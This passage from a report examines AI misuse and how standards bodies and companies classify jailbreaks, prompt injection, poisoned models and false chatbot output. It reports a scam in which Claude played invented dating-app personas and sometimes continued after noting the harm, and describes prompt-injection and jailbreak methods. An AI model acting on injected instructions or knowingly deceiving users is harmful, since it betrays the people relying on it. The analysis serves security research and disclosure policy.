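The low reach of these operations is hard to interpret. Companies shut some of them down before they could build an audience, and the most successful ones may have gone unnoticed. The companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

### Fraud and phishing

Fraud can succeed without a large audience. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams and fake legal services among the cases OpenAI had found, and notes that these schemes followed long-standing tactics.

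Anthropic's report describes a much larger case, in which a Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for live video calls, which Claude could not do, and mixed them in at a ratio of roughly one to three.

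The studio did not need a jailbreak in the usual sense. Its system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and continued anyway. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness. Anthropic does not say how much money the users lost.

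Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes phishing attackers researching and deceiving targets faster. Such observations don't show how many people fall for the messages, but an experiment can. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people. Of those who got a generic email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the tool produced with a person's help.

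With about 25 people in each group, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts, but the gap between the generic and the personalised emails is too large to be explained by chance. A click is also only the first step, since the victim still has to type in a password or send money.

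### Harm compared with what attackers could already do

A criminal who uses a model might have done as much damage without it. The marginal effect leaves out that part of the harm:

marginal effect = harm with the model − harm with the tools the attacker already had

The effect depends heavily on what the people using the AI would have done without it. In the phishing experiment, the automated tool would have saved time for an expert who already wrote personalised emails, but it would have added nothing per email. A criminal who had been sending generic emails would have gained 42 percentage points. Similarly, the AI fundraiser was worth 14.7 pence per person to a charity that already had canvassers and 21.3 pence to one that had none.

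Sometimes older methods were enough for the attacker. The Russian campaign promoted a fake research institute with a website full of articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from other websites. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the site, so they would still have had the articles if it had refused.

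Anthropic calls the extra harm that AI makes possible "uplift", and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This is an informed estimate, because nobody can observe the same operation without the model. Controlled experiments can compare results with and without a model, but only for one step at a time between output and harm.

### Whether production is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown. They say there was already far more misinformation than most people want to read, so making it easier to produce adds little. In their view, it is limited by people's attention and by the means of reaching them. The fake news sites with 8,913 articles and hardly any readers support this argument, as does the radio station, which already had an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose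 results might seem to contradict it, also say that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The argument is weaker when the attacker has to deal with each victim individually. Someone can copy an article thousands of times, but a romance scam needs a new reply to every message, and until recently a person had to write it. The cost of that labor limited such scams, and the dating apps show how far a model can remove that limit. Conversation is also more persuasive than broadcasting. In the 2025 study, talking to an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

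Personalisation is a less reliable reason for concern. In political conversations, giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. It may matter more in phishing and impersonation. A phishing email has to look relevant to the recipient before they will click. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his name. Those contacts already knew and presumably trusted him, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments were talking to a stranger.

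### When people are deceived by their own assistant

Propagandists have to find readers for what a model writes, and people's limited attention makes that harder. It protects a resident much less when they ask an assistant about the tap water and get an answer based on a planted page. The resident wanted an answer and will probably read it, so the attacker only has to get the page into the search results. The resident may also be about to act, since people often ask about water or medicine because they have a decision to make.

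There is little direct evidence of how false chatbot output affects users. Audits of chatbots don't measure how many ordinary users ask about a false claim, whether they believe the answer or what they do afterwards. The persuasion experiments are an imperfect guide, because the researchers told the AI to argue for one side and didn't tell participants that it was an AI. Users of an assistant know it is an AI and expect it to act in their interest. That could make them trust it more, or they could ask for a source and check it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, so knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect users much.

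Companies could measure some of this. If a chatbot repeated a false claim for a week, the company could search its logs to count how many users asked about it and how many received the false answer. Outsiders have no access to those logs, and even the logs would not show whether users acted on the answer, for example by no longer drinking the water.

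## How standards bodies and companies classify these outputs

Classification schemes have different purposes, so one can treat a chatbot's false answer as an integrity violation, another can treat it as a content issue, and a third might not cover it. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot tell residents that their clean tap water is contaminated. The researcher might report it to the company behind the chatbot, which has to decide whether it pays for reports of that kind. The researcher might also request an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the people who run the catalogue have to decide whether the discovery is a vulnerability. Other bodies, such as NIST, publish taxonomies that sort attacks by type without assessing particular products.

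### What earns a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2024-3303, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers. Many CNAs, including OpenAI, are companies that number the flaws in their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

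The second part goes further than an older CVE definition, which still appears on the *Vulnerabilities* page of NIST's US national vulnerability database. Under the older definition, a vulnerability must be a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and is usually fixed by changing code. A poisoned model can have faultless code but a falsehood spread across its weights, so the newer wording about behaviours fits it more easily.

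The CVE Program's rules for recognising a vulnerability do not mention jailbreaks or false output, so a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to apply more general rules, most of which are recommendations rather than requirements. One of these is that a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The program's examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, or some other violation of security policy. An ordinary error, such as a chatbot confusing two towns with similar names, has none of these effects.

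The rule that most closely fits jailbreaks covers safeguards that are widely known to be imperfect. Getting past such a safeguard should not count as a vulnerability unless the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. A virus scanner's failure to detect a new virus, for instance, should not count. Refusal training and output filters seem to be safeguards of this kind. But a coding mistake that switched a filter off whenever a message exceeded a certain length could qualify as a vulnerability.

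The rules also let a CNA treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious, as with a trojan horse or backdoor. PoisonGPT, a copy of an open model altered to name the wrong first man on the moon, could qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on planted documents, because nobody modified the finished product.

A prompt injection that changes only an answer is harder to classify. It gives the attacker no access to an account and leaves the chatbot running, so it would have to violate a security policy to count as a vulnerability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives instructions in a fetched web page no authority. A CVE Numbering Authority might treat that rule as a security policy or as a description of how the model should behave.

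CNAs must not decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI. If they cannot reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, they should assign an identifier so that people can refer to what the CVE Program calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such issues develops, the programme must consider changing its rules.

The procedure also limits a company's say over its own chatbot, because the company can refuse to assign a number but cannot stop another CNA from assigning one. Suppose the researcher has already published the tap water discovery. They must first approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the company that makes the product. If the company refuses, has announced in advance that it does not number such issues, or fails to answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root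 finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The company has more influence when it accepts the report, because other CNAs should agree with a supplier that decides its own product has a vulnerability.

### Names for causes and techniques

A CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one or more products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains, lists the general kinds of mistake that lead to such flaws. A CVE record can cite a CWE entry as the cause.

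MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE allows people to cite it as the cause of real vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2024-3303, which appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a European vulnerability database. This vulnerability meant an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue (a discussion thread about a software project) from GitLab, a platform for developers. Although the attack manipulates a model, the record describes a loss of confidentiality.

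The entry does not cover everything people call prompt injection. The root cause may be a different weakness if the main concern is jailbreaking or third-party text that the product should not have trusted, according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

A second entry, MITRE's *CWE-1426*, comes closer to covering false output. It applies when a product does not adequately check a generative model's output against the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". A medical chatbot whose operator forbids false health claims but never checks for them seems to meet this definition, with or without an attacker. MITRE discourages people from citing the entry as the cause of real vulnerabilities, but GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three CVE records that do. The most recent concerns a way around a security feature in GitHub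 Copilot and Visual Studio Code, two programming tools, which is again a conventional security problem rather than a falsehood.

MITRE's *CWE-1434* covers insecure settings for the inference parameters, such as temperature, that control how a model generates text. MITRE allows this entry to be used to classify real vulnerabilities, so a product that makes many errors because of a bad setting could have a recognised weakness even if nobody attacked it.

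MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Prompt Injection*, a web page that matches the names different frameworks use, gives the technique's identifier as AML.T0051 in ATLAS and NISTAML.018 in NIST's taxonomy. An ATLAS entry can help a security team plan its tests, but it does not imply that a product is defective if the technique works on it.

### NIST's attackers and OWASP's errors

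NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants to achieve. Its broad definition of an integrity violation covers both a hidden command that changes a chatbot's answer about tap water and training data poisoned for the same purpose. It classifies jailbreaks as misuse, which means getting around the limits set by a system's owner. The taxonomy does not cover errors that no attacker caused.

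The first part of the CVE definition lists confidentiality, integrity and availability, and none of these corresponds to misuse. A jailbreak can therefore have a settled place in NIST's taxonomy but no obvious place in the CVE catalogue.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, includes misinformation in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" and defines it as false or misleading output that appears credible. It names hallucination, in which a model invents content that sounds accurate, as a major cause, along with biased training data and incomplete information. It also discusses overreliance, in which users trust the output without checking it.

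OWASP states that a chatbot's false output can cause harm without a malicious attacker. In one of its scenarios, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP also cites a real case in which Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed travellers. The harms it considers include reputational damage and legal liability, as well as security breaches.

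In another scenario, an attacker exploits accidental errors without manipulating the model. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. The attacker asks popular assistants for help, notes which invented names come up often, and publishes malicious packages under those names. When a programmer follows an assistant's advice and installs one, the attacker gains unauthorised access to the programmer's system.

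OWASP's list has separate entries for deliberate manipulation. It describes prompt injection as prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. Other entries cover data and model poisoning and weaknesses in retrieval systems. The retrieval weaknesses matter because OWASP's first suggestion for reducing misinformation is to retrieve information from trusted databases, and an attacker may be able to plant a document in one.

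### A numbered jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University receives US government funding and publishes numbered notes about security problems. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* as note VU#667211. That number is CERT/CC's own, and the note gives no CVE identifier.

The first jailbreak affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the second affected seven of them. Almost the same wording worked on each product, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get content such as phishing emails and malicious code. It added that the systemic weakness raised the risk of such an attack.

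The vend的 responses show that the classification was unsettled. The note states that various vendors had replied and altered their services, but its list of seven vendors includes a reply only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving its protections. The list accordingly marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, while the main text names it among the affected products.

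### How much of this reaches the CVE list

Few CVE records concern attacks on models. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025.

| Type of record | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional flaws in software that AI products depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks that exploit the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
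| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The system then matched the second group to the categories in NIST's taxonomy, some of which had little coverage. Records of attacks on the AI itself have become more common since 2024.

The figure of 670 is sensitive to sorting errors. If the agents had wrongly placed just 0.25% of the unrelated records in that group, about 315 of the 670 would be false alarms. The figure also does not measure how often such attacks happen, because a record exists only if someone reported the flaw and a CNA accepted it. A false answer about tap water that a company treated as a content issue would not appear in the data.

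According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the CVE Program's AI working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. It was intended to explain when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE identifier, and prompt injection was one of its subjects. The group told the board that most issues arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. On that view, a CVE Numbering Authority would look first at what an application lets a manipulated model do, such as read private files, and give less attention to the false answer itself.

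The CVE Program (2026) also held an online forum on 30 July 2026 about AI as a tool for finding flaws in software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described a flood of reports, including many duplicates and false alarms. The published notes contain almost nothing about the behaviour of models. Some participants listed "prompt attacks" among the new risks of adopting AI, along with problems such as data leakage, but the forum did not discuss whether a jailbreak or a false answer should get an identifier.

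One speaker at the forum pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not establish whether an organisation should fix it first. A jailbreak could therefore receive a CVE identifier without contradicting CERT/CC's judgement that its severity is low.

### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft publishes one classification for AI security vulnerabilities and another for content issues. The first includes prompt injection, which Microsoft defines as the ability to inject instructions that make a model produce unintended output with a specific security impact. The severity depends on that impact:

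- An attack is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.
- It is Important if the attacker can do the same things but the user first has to click on something.

Microsoft also lists a third impact, in which the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output, but neither rating covers it. A hidden command that made an assistant send a resident's files to a stranger could be rated Critical, but one that made it falsely report that the water was contaminated would not be, unless it also had one of the more serious effects.

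The list of content issues has 11 categories. Three of them concern the outputs discussed here:

- **Information integrity** covers false, misleading or incomplete content that someone created to deceive people or manipulate public understanding.
- **Election integrity** covers content that distorts or invents information about elections in order to mislead.
- **Malicious uses** covers content that makes harmful, unlawful or unethical activity much easier, particularly if it reveals information or tools that are not widely available.

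Microsoft does not assign severity ratings to content issues. It decides only whether an issue is in scope for investigation, and considers how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the product. It mostly investigates finished services rather than experimental ones. It describes the area as "an emerging space" and welcomes reports about harm to society.

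The first two categories require an intent to deceive, so they cover a jailbreak that produces a hoax, where the user wants to deceive someone, but not an ordinary mistake about the tap water. It is less clear whether they cover a planted page. The person who wrote it meant to deceive, but the user who asked about the water did not, and Microsoft does not specify whose intent matters.

Microsoft's vulnerability list covers attacks that manipulate individual responses without changing the model, and attacks that extract information from a model. It has no entry for poisoned training data, but Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything not on the list at its discretion.

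### What Google and OpenAI pay for

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. A programme's scope defines which reports the company will pay for, and it can exclude some of what the company considers harmful.

Google published its first detailed criteria for AI products in October 2023, as part of a programme for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe these risks as features that can cause unexpected damage when people use them in unexpected ways. Google would pay for a prompt injection that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or belongings, or for one that affected a tool whose response led directly to decisions about other users. It would not pay for misleading or false content that people generated in their own sessions, such as through jailbreaks or hallucinations.

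Similarly, a report about manipulated training data or a backdoor met the criteria only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. If an attacker had poisoned a model to tell every resident falsely that the water was contaminated, the falsehood alone would not have qualified. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337.

In October 2025, Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google wants people to report problems with content through the reporting tools in its products instead, where they can attach details such as the model and the context.

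The new programme defines its scope by an attack's effect, covering attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. The highest reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps. A prompt injection that did this would presumably qualify. The persistent manipulation category might also cover false entries in an assistant's memory.

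In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems excluded from its bug bounty program. One aim was to find objective ways to judge their impact and to recognise when two reports describe the same issue.

OpenAI has different rules for assigning CVE identifiers and for paying rewards. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its content policies, and asks people to report them through other channels. It still calls these problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

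The policy also has a second limit, unrelated to model behaviour. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program people install, and not to flaws on its own servers. ChatGPT's models run on those servers, so even a serious conventional flaw there might get no identifier from OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore infer little from a missing identifier about how serious the company considers a problem.

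In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm even if they do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

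That threshold excludes attacks that could still matter at scale. A hijack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although it would affect about 1,000 of 10,000 users who encountered the planted text. OpenAI does not specify how many attempts a researcher must make, and with few attempts the result depends heavily on chance. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts.

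OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope and will not reward results such as rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It occasionally runs private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risks. It may also reward other reports if the flaw directly harms users and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix it. A report of a planted page that made ChatGPT give dangerous medical advice might qualify, but a report of a model's general tendency to treat its input as true probably would not, because that tendency has no specific fix.

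### Anthropic's wider invitation

Anthropic is more open to reports about what its models produce. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) counts it among nine companies that actively support reports about AI, and quotes its policy as seeking "any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude. The company has also had testers look for universal jailbreaks as part of its work on classifiers.

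The invitation to report safety concerns is broad enough to cover a jailbreak or a manipulated answer, but it does not guarantee a reward or a CVE identifier for either.

### The four cases under each scheme

The table applies these rules to four ways a chatbot could come to report that clean water is contaminated. It leaves out CWE and ATLAS, which list causes and techniques, and Anthropic, whose invitation does not distinguish between the cases.

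| Scheme | Plain error | Jailbreak | Prompt injection that alters an answer | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Not a vulnerability without a security impact | No specific rule; getting past an imperfect safeguard usually does not count | Depends on whether it violates a security policy | May count if someone modified the product to make it malicious |
| NIST's taxonomy | Not included | Misuse | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
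| OWASP's 2025 list | Misinformation | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Data and model poisoning |
| Microsoft | Outside the categories for false content, which require intent | Content issue with no severity rating | Listed as prompt injection, but Critical or Important only if it also exposes data or allows privileged actions | No entry; Microsoft decides |
| Google | No reward | No reward | No reward for the altered answer alone | Under the 2023 criteria, a reward only if the output changed a victim's account or data |
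| OpenAI | No CVE identifier | No CVE identifier; outside the Safety Bug Bounty | Not listed unless the text hijacks an agent into a harmful action or a leak | No specific rule |

NIST and OWASP both have a category for an answer that an attacker has altered, even if the attack has no other effect. The three companies mostly look for a further effect, such as stolen data or a changed account.

A planted page that contains a false claim but no command is harder still to classify. It is not prompt injection in Microsoft's sense, because the page contains no instruction. NIST's definition of an integrity violation can cover it, since the attacker makes the system fail at its task. Whether it counts for OWASP probably depends on whether one describes it as misinformation or as a weakness in retrieval.

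### The policies of 264 vendors

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have unusually detailed rules. To see what the rest of the industry does, Piao and colleagues looked for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies drawn from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report vulnerabilities. Among the policies of the other 168, 48 mentioned AI issues.

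Within those policies, they counted how often companies placed each type of issue in or out of scope.

| Type of issue | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
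| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The introduction to the paper gives 17% for hallucinations, but one policy out of seven is 14%.

These percentages describe only the policies that mention the issue. The 27% for jailbreaks represents three companies, or about 1% of all 264, that explicitly accepted reports of them. Most of the others did not mention jailbreaks in their policies but might still accept a report.

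The small numbers also make the percentages unstable. If one more of the 11 policies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have been 36%. The row for harmful output combines several problems, so it is a poor measure of how companies treat disinformation. Priceline describes the category as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses", while "insecure output" may refer to output that creates a conventional security vulnerability.

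The broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. Companies nearly always accepted issues they could describe in terms of data or access, and were much less likely to accept issues that consisted only of what the model wrote. Google's criteria at the time covered poisoned training data only if the output changed a victim's account or data, so the high figure for data poisoning does not mean that all the companies would accept a planted falsehood.

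Of 33 company programmes that published their rewards for AI issues, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before Google excluded prompt injections from its AI rewards and before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. The policies had been changing quickly, and Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes across 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, mostly to which products or issues were in scope. They also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved harmful content, the kind of problem companies were least consistent about accepting.

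## The arguments for and against calling them vulnerabilities

People who disagree about whether a manipulated answer is a vulnerability often define the word differently. Some mean a defect in a particular product that an engineer can find and repair, while others mean any weakness that lets an attacker harm someone, whether or not anyone can repair it.

### An identifier that helps nobody fix anything

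In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, presents the most detailed case against giving CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. During a successful jailbreak, the model still computes an output from its input as it always does, so in NVIDIA's view nothing in the model has failed.

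For any proposed identifier, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is nearly always no. Since attackers can manipulate any model they can query freely, a record would only repeat that models are open to a known kind of attack. A water company that runs such a model would learn about the problem but have no patch to install.

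NVIDIA supports this by comparing jailbreaks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database and works out secret data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the website that passed on the queries. Similarly, NVIDIA blames a successful jailbreak on the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

NVIDIA makes an exception for some poisoned models, which it accepts may deserve an identifier. An attacker who plants a backdoor produces a specific set of weights with a reproducible fault, so users can identify the file and stop using it. Even so, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and files come from are often a better remedy.

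The comparison with SQL injection also supports the other side. Careless handling of queries is a weakness common to many websites, yet each affected product can get its own identifier because each needs its own repair. NVIDIA's argument is therefore mainly about where to attach the identifier. It would rule out an identifier for a file of weights, but not for applications such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which residents use to ask about their water.

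The degree of the weakness also differs greatly between models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them on four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

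| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

Success rates for prompt injection show a similar spread across models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. They compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

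A model that scores zero may still be open to a jailbreak. Less than a week after FAR.AI published its results, its head, Adam Gleave, wrote with Rich Barton-Cooper that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI also tested weapons and hacking, not disinformation. Still, someone choosing a model could use such results, which undermines the claim that information about a specific model helps nobody. But a published score may be more useful to that buyer than a CVE identifier, which would not distinguish 2.3% from 94.3%.

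### A user who has broken into nothing

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a hoax about tap water has not read anyone else's data, changed a stored record or interrupted a service. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) likewise argues that a model that produces hateful language on demand does not violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. But if a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, that breaches confidentiality. The shop can then rate the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to score severity from 0 to 10.

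One can reply that a safeguard is a control, and getting past a control is a security failure even if the user stays within their own account. A bank customer who finds a way to exceed the daily withdrawal limit hasn't entered anyone else's account, but the bank would still want its security team to fix the problem.

The strength of this comparison depends on what the control protects. The withdrawal limit protects money, and a refusal to write advanced hacking code may deny attackers an ability that most of them lack. But a refusal to write a false notice about tap water protects very little, because the user could write the notice by hand. The reply is therefore weak for most disinformation, though much stronger for some other jailbreaks.

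### Truth has no specification

A water company decides beforehand who may read its bills, so a tester can check whether strangers can read them. But no rule lists the correct answer to every question someone might ask a chatbot.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use a spam filter to illustrate the problem. Everyone expects the filter to make mistakes, so a report that it missed one message is of little use. Even a report of thousands of missed messages may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get messages past the filter.

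Complicated rules make it harder for an outsider to tell a flaw from an understandable mistake. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system. A report may look damning without revealing a flaw. The company may also reject a valid report by claiming that the system is within its normal error rate, which the outsider can't check.

But for some attacks, the tester doesn't need to know what is true. Suppose a page contains a hidden command to call the town's water contaminated. The tester can ask a chatbot the same question about the water many times, with and without the command on the page. If the chatbot says "contaminated" far more often when the command is there, the page's author is controlling the answer. This would be a failure even if the water were contaminated, because the author had no authority to instruct the model.

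The same test doesn't show whether a page that contains only a false claim influenced the answer improperly. Removing the page may change the answer, but so may removing an honest newspaper report. The tester must also show that the page's claim is false or that its author meant to deceive.

People don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak either. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken through the model's safety controls, and that Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the model's safety classifiers. A developer's rules can serve as a specification only if outsiders know them in enough detail to judge such a dispute.

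### Too many reports

Security teams also worry about volume. Sixty jailbreak techniques can form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, and attackers can reword each of these endlessly. If each of the 448 jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 received an identifier, one model would add hundreds of records to the catalogue, many of them probably about the same weakness. People who had to read them would have less time for a flaw that exposes customers' bills.

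Grouping jailbreak reports by cause would reduce the work of handling them. A website with one badly written database query needs one identifier, however many malicious inputs exploit it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also points out that some defences block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But a company can only group reports by cause if it knows why each attack works. Researchers only partly understand this, and two jailbreaks that look alike may need different fixes.

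If the reports go to a content team, that team still has to handle them. Google recommends reporting jailbreaks through the buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they received no acknowledgement and couldn't track what happened to their reports, and the form had no room to explain the method behind a harmful answer. A company that collects reports this way may receive just as many but learn less from each.

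### Altering what another person reads

The case for calling something a vulnerability is strongest when a stranger manipulates the answer to someone else's request. Supporters compare hidden commands to cross-site scripting, a well-known attack on websites. An attacker might leave a comment containing code on a water company's site. If the site fails to make the code harmless, a visitor's browser runs it as though the company had written it, and the code could steal the visitor's login or replace a notice about water quality. Security teams treat this as a vulnerability in the site, although the browser ran the code as designed.

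A hidden command also reaches its victim through a service the victim trusts. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, likewise groups prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

Engineers can block code injected into a website more reliably than English instructions injected into an assistant. A website can convert the characters that mark the start of code into harmless text, because browsers read code by fixed rules. An English instruction has no such characters, and Resilient Cyber concludes that natural language makes the boundary between legitimate use and manipulation much harder to define. A complete repair is therefore less likely, but the stranger who wrote the instruction still had no authority to instruct the assistant.

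A plain false claim is more like search-engine spam. To rank higher, a publisher may fill pages with popular search phrases or pay other sites to link to them. Search companies treat this as abuse and demote or remove the pages, but they don't call it a break-in, because the publisher changed only their own site and the search engine processed it like any other. The false page about tap water and the articles that the Pravda network publishes in bulk fit this description.

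Readers can spot spam more easily in a list of search results, where each result shows the name of its site, than in a chatbot's answer, which may blend several pages in the chatbot's own words. This can make the deception more effective, but it doesn't mean that the publisher has entered a system or changed a record without permission. The comparison with search spam fails if the attacker broke into the water company's site or slipped a document into its private collection.

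Earlier decisions about filters don't settle which flaws count as vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness in Proofpoint's email protection system that could let outsiders build a copy of its model from the scores it revealed. The weakness received a CVE identifier, although an attacker would have needed a great many examples to exploit it. The CERT Coordination Center published a note about a flaw researchers found in Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE identifier.

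### Reports with no channel, deadline or protection

Calling something a vulnerability has practical consequences for the person who finds it. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software, a researcher tells the supplier about a problem and allows a limited time for a fix before publishing. Cattell and colleagues note that following this process also protects researchers, because it shows good faith and helps them avoid legal conflict.

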